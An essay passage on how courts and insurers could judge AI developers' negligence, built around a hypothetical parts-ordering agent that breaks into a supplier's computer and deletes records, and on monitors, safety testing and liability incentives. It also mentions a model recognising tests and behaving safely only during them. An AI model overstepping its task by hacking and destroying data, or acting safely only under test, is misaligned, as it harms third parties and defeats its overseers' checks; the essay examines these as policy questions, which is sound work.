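### How could a judge tell whether a developer was careful?

Suppose a transport company uses an AI agent to order spare parts. The agent can't find a price, so it breaks into a supplier's computer and deletes some records. The supplier sues the agent's developer for $20 million. Running a monitor that blocks such attacks would have cost the developer $2 million a year. The court has to decide whether the developer was negligent not to run one.

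In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for such cases. Roughly, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. The judge knows the cost of the monitor and the size of the loss, but not how much the monitor would have helped. With invented figures, the answer could go either way:

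| Yearly chance of a break-in without the monitor | With the monitor | Expected saving | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | $5 million | Yes |
| 6% | 1% | $1 million | No |

The judge can't tell from one break-in which row is right. To find out, somebody has to run the agent many times in similar situations, with and without the monitor, and count the attacks. Safety labs do this kind of work, as Anthropic did when it investigated its own incidents.

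An insurer needs the same numbers before the accident to decide whether the monitor justifies a discount of up to $5 million or only $1 million. Without them, it may charge careful and careless developers the same, or refuse to cover either.

The judge also has to decide what the developer should have known. If a lab had published a test for such break-ins a year earlier, the developer could hardly claim that they were unforeseeable. Standards can also help the developer. MeriTalk describes a proposal under which an optional safety certificate would count in court as evidence that a developer had met the standard of care. Opacity matters less in this case than it first seemed, because the judge doesn't need an explanation of the agent's weights. The judge does need to know how often the agent attacks, and finding that out requires good tests.

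### Partners that can get in each other's way

Liability and incident reports help labs in return. For example, AISI and Anthropic both built new tests after their incidents in 2026. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents that they would not show a lab voluntarily.

Economic theory supports combining safety rules set in advance with liability for harm afterward. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulation alone falls short because regulators know too little, and liability alone falls short because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay, so using both is generally better. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen found that rules set in advance can complement liability by correcting the distortions that arise when companies can't predict how a court will judge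 them.

These models are about regulation, and a lab that only gives advice adds less than a regulator does. But a lab can supply the knowledge that regulators lack in Shavell's model, and courts can use that knowledge even when no regulator exists.

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which can discourage useful innovation. They suggest that companies that meet safety standards should sometimes be free of liability and sometimes just face smaller penalties. For AI companies that pass a lab's tests, smaller penalties seem wiser at present. If passing ended all liability, a developer would have little reason to look for dangers the tests missed, and it could escape liability because its model recognised the tests and behaved safely only during them.

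Liability can also discourage testing. A victim can use a developer's own test results in court if they reveal a danger, so a cautious lawyer may advise against testing. California's reporting rules have a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI points out that large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but can choose how thorough those assessments are. A company can therefore report less by looking less carefully. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of testing, and courts could treat a failure to test as evidence of negligence. Both would need somebody to keep the required tests up to date.
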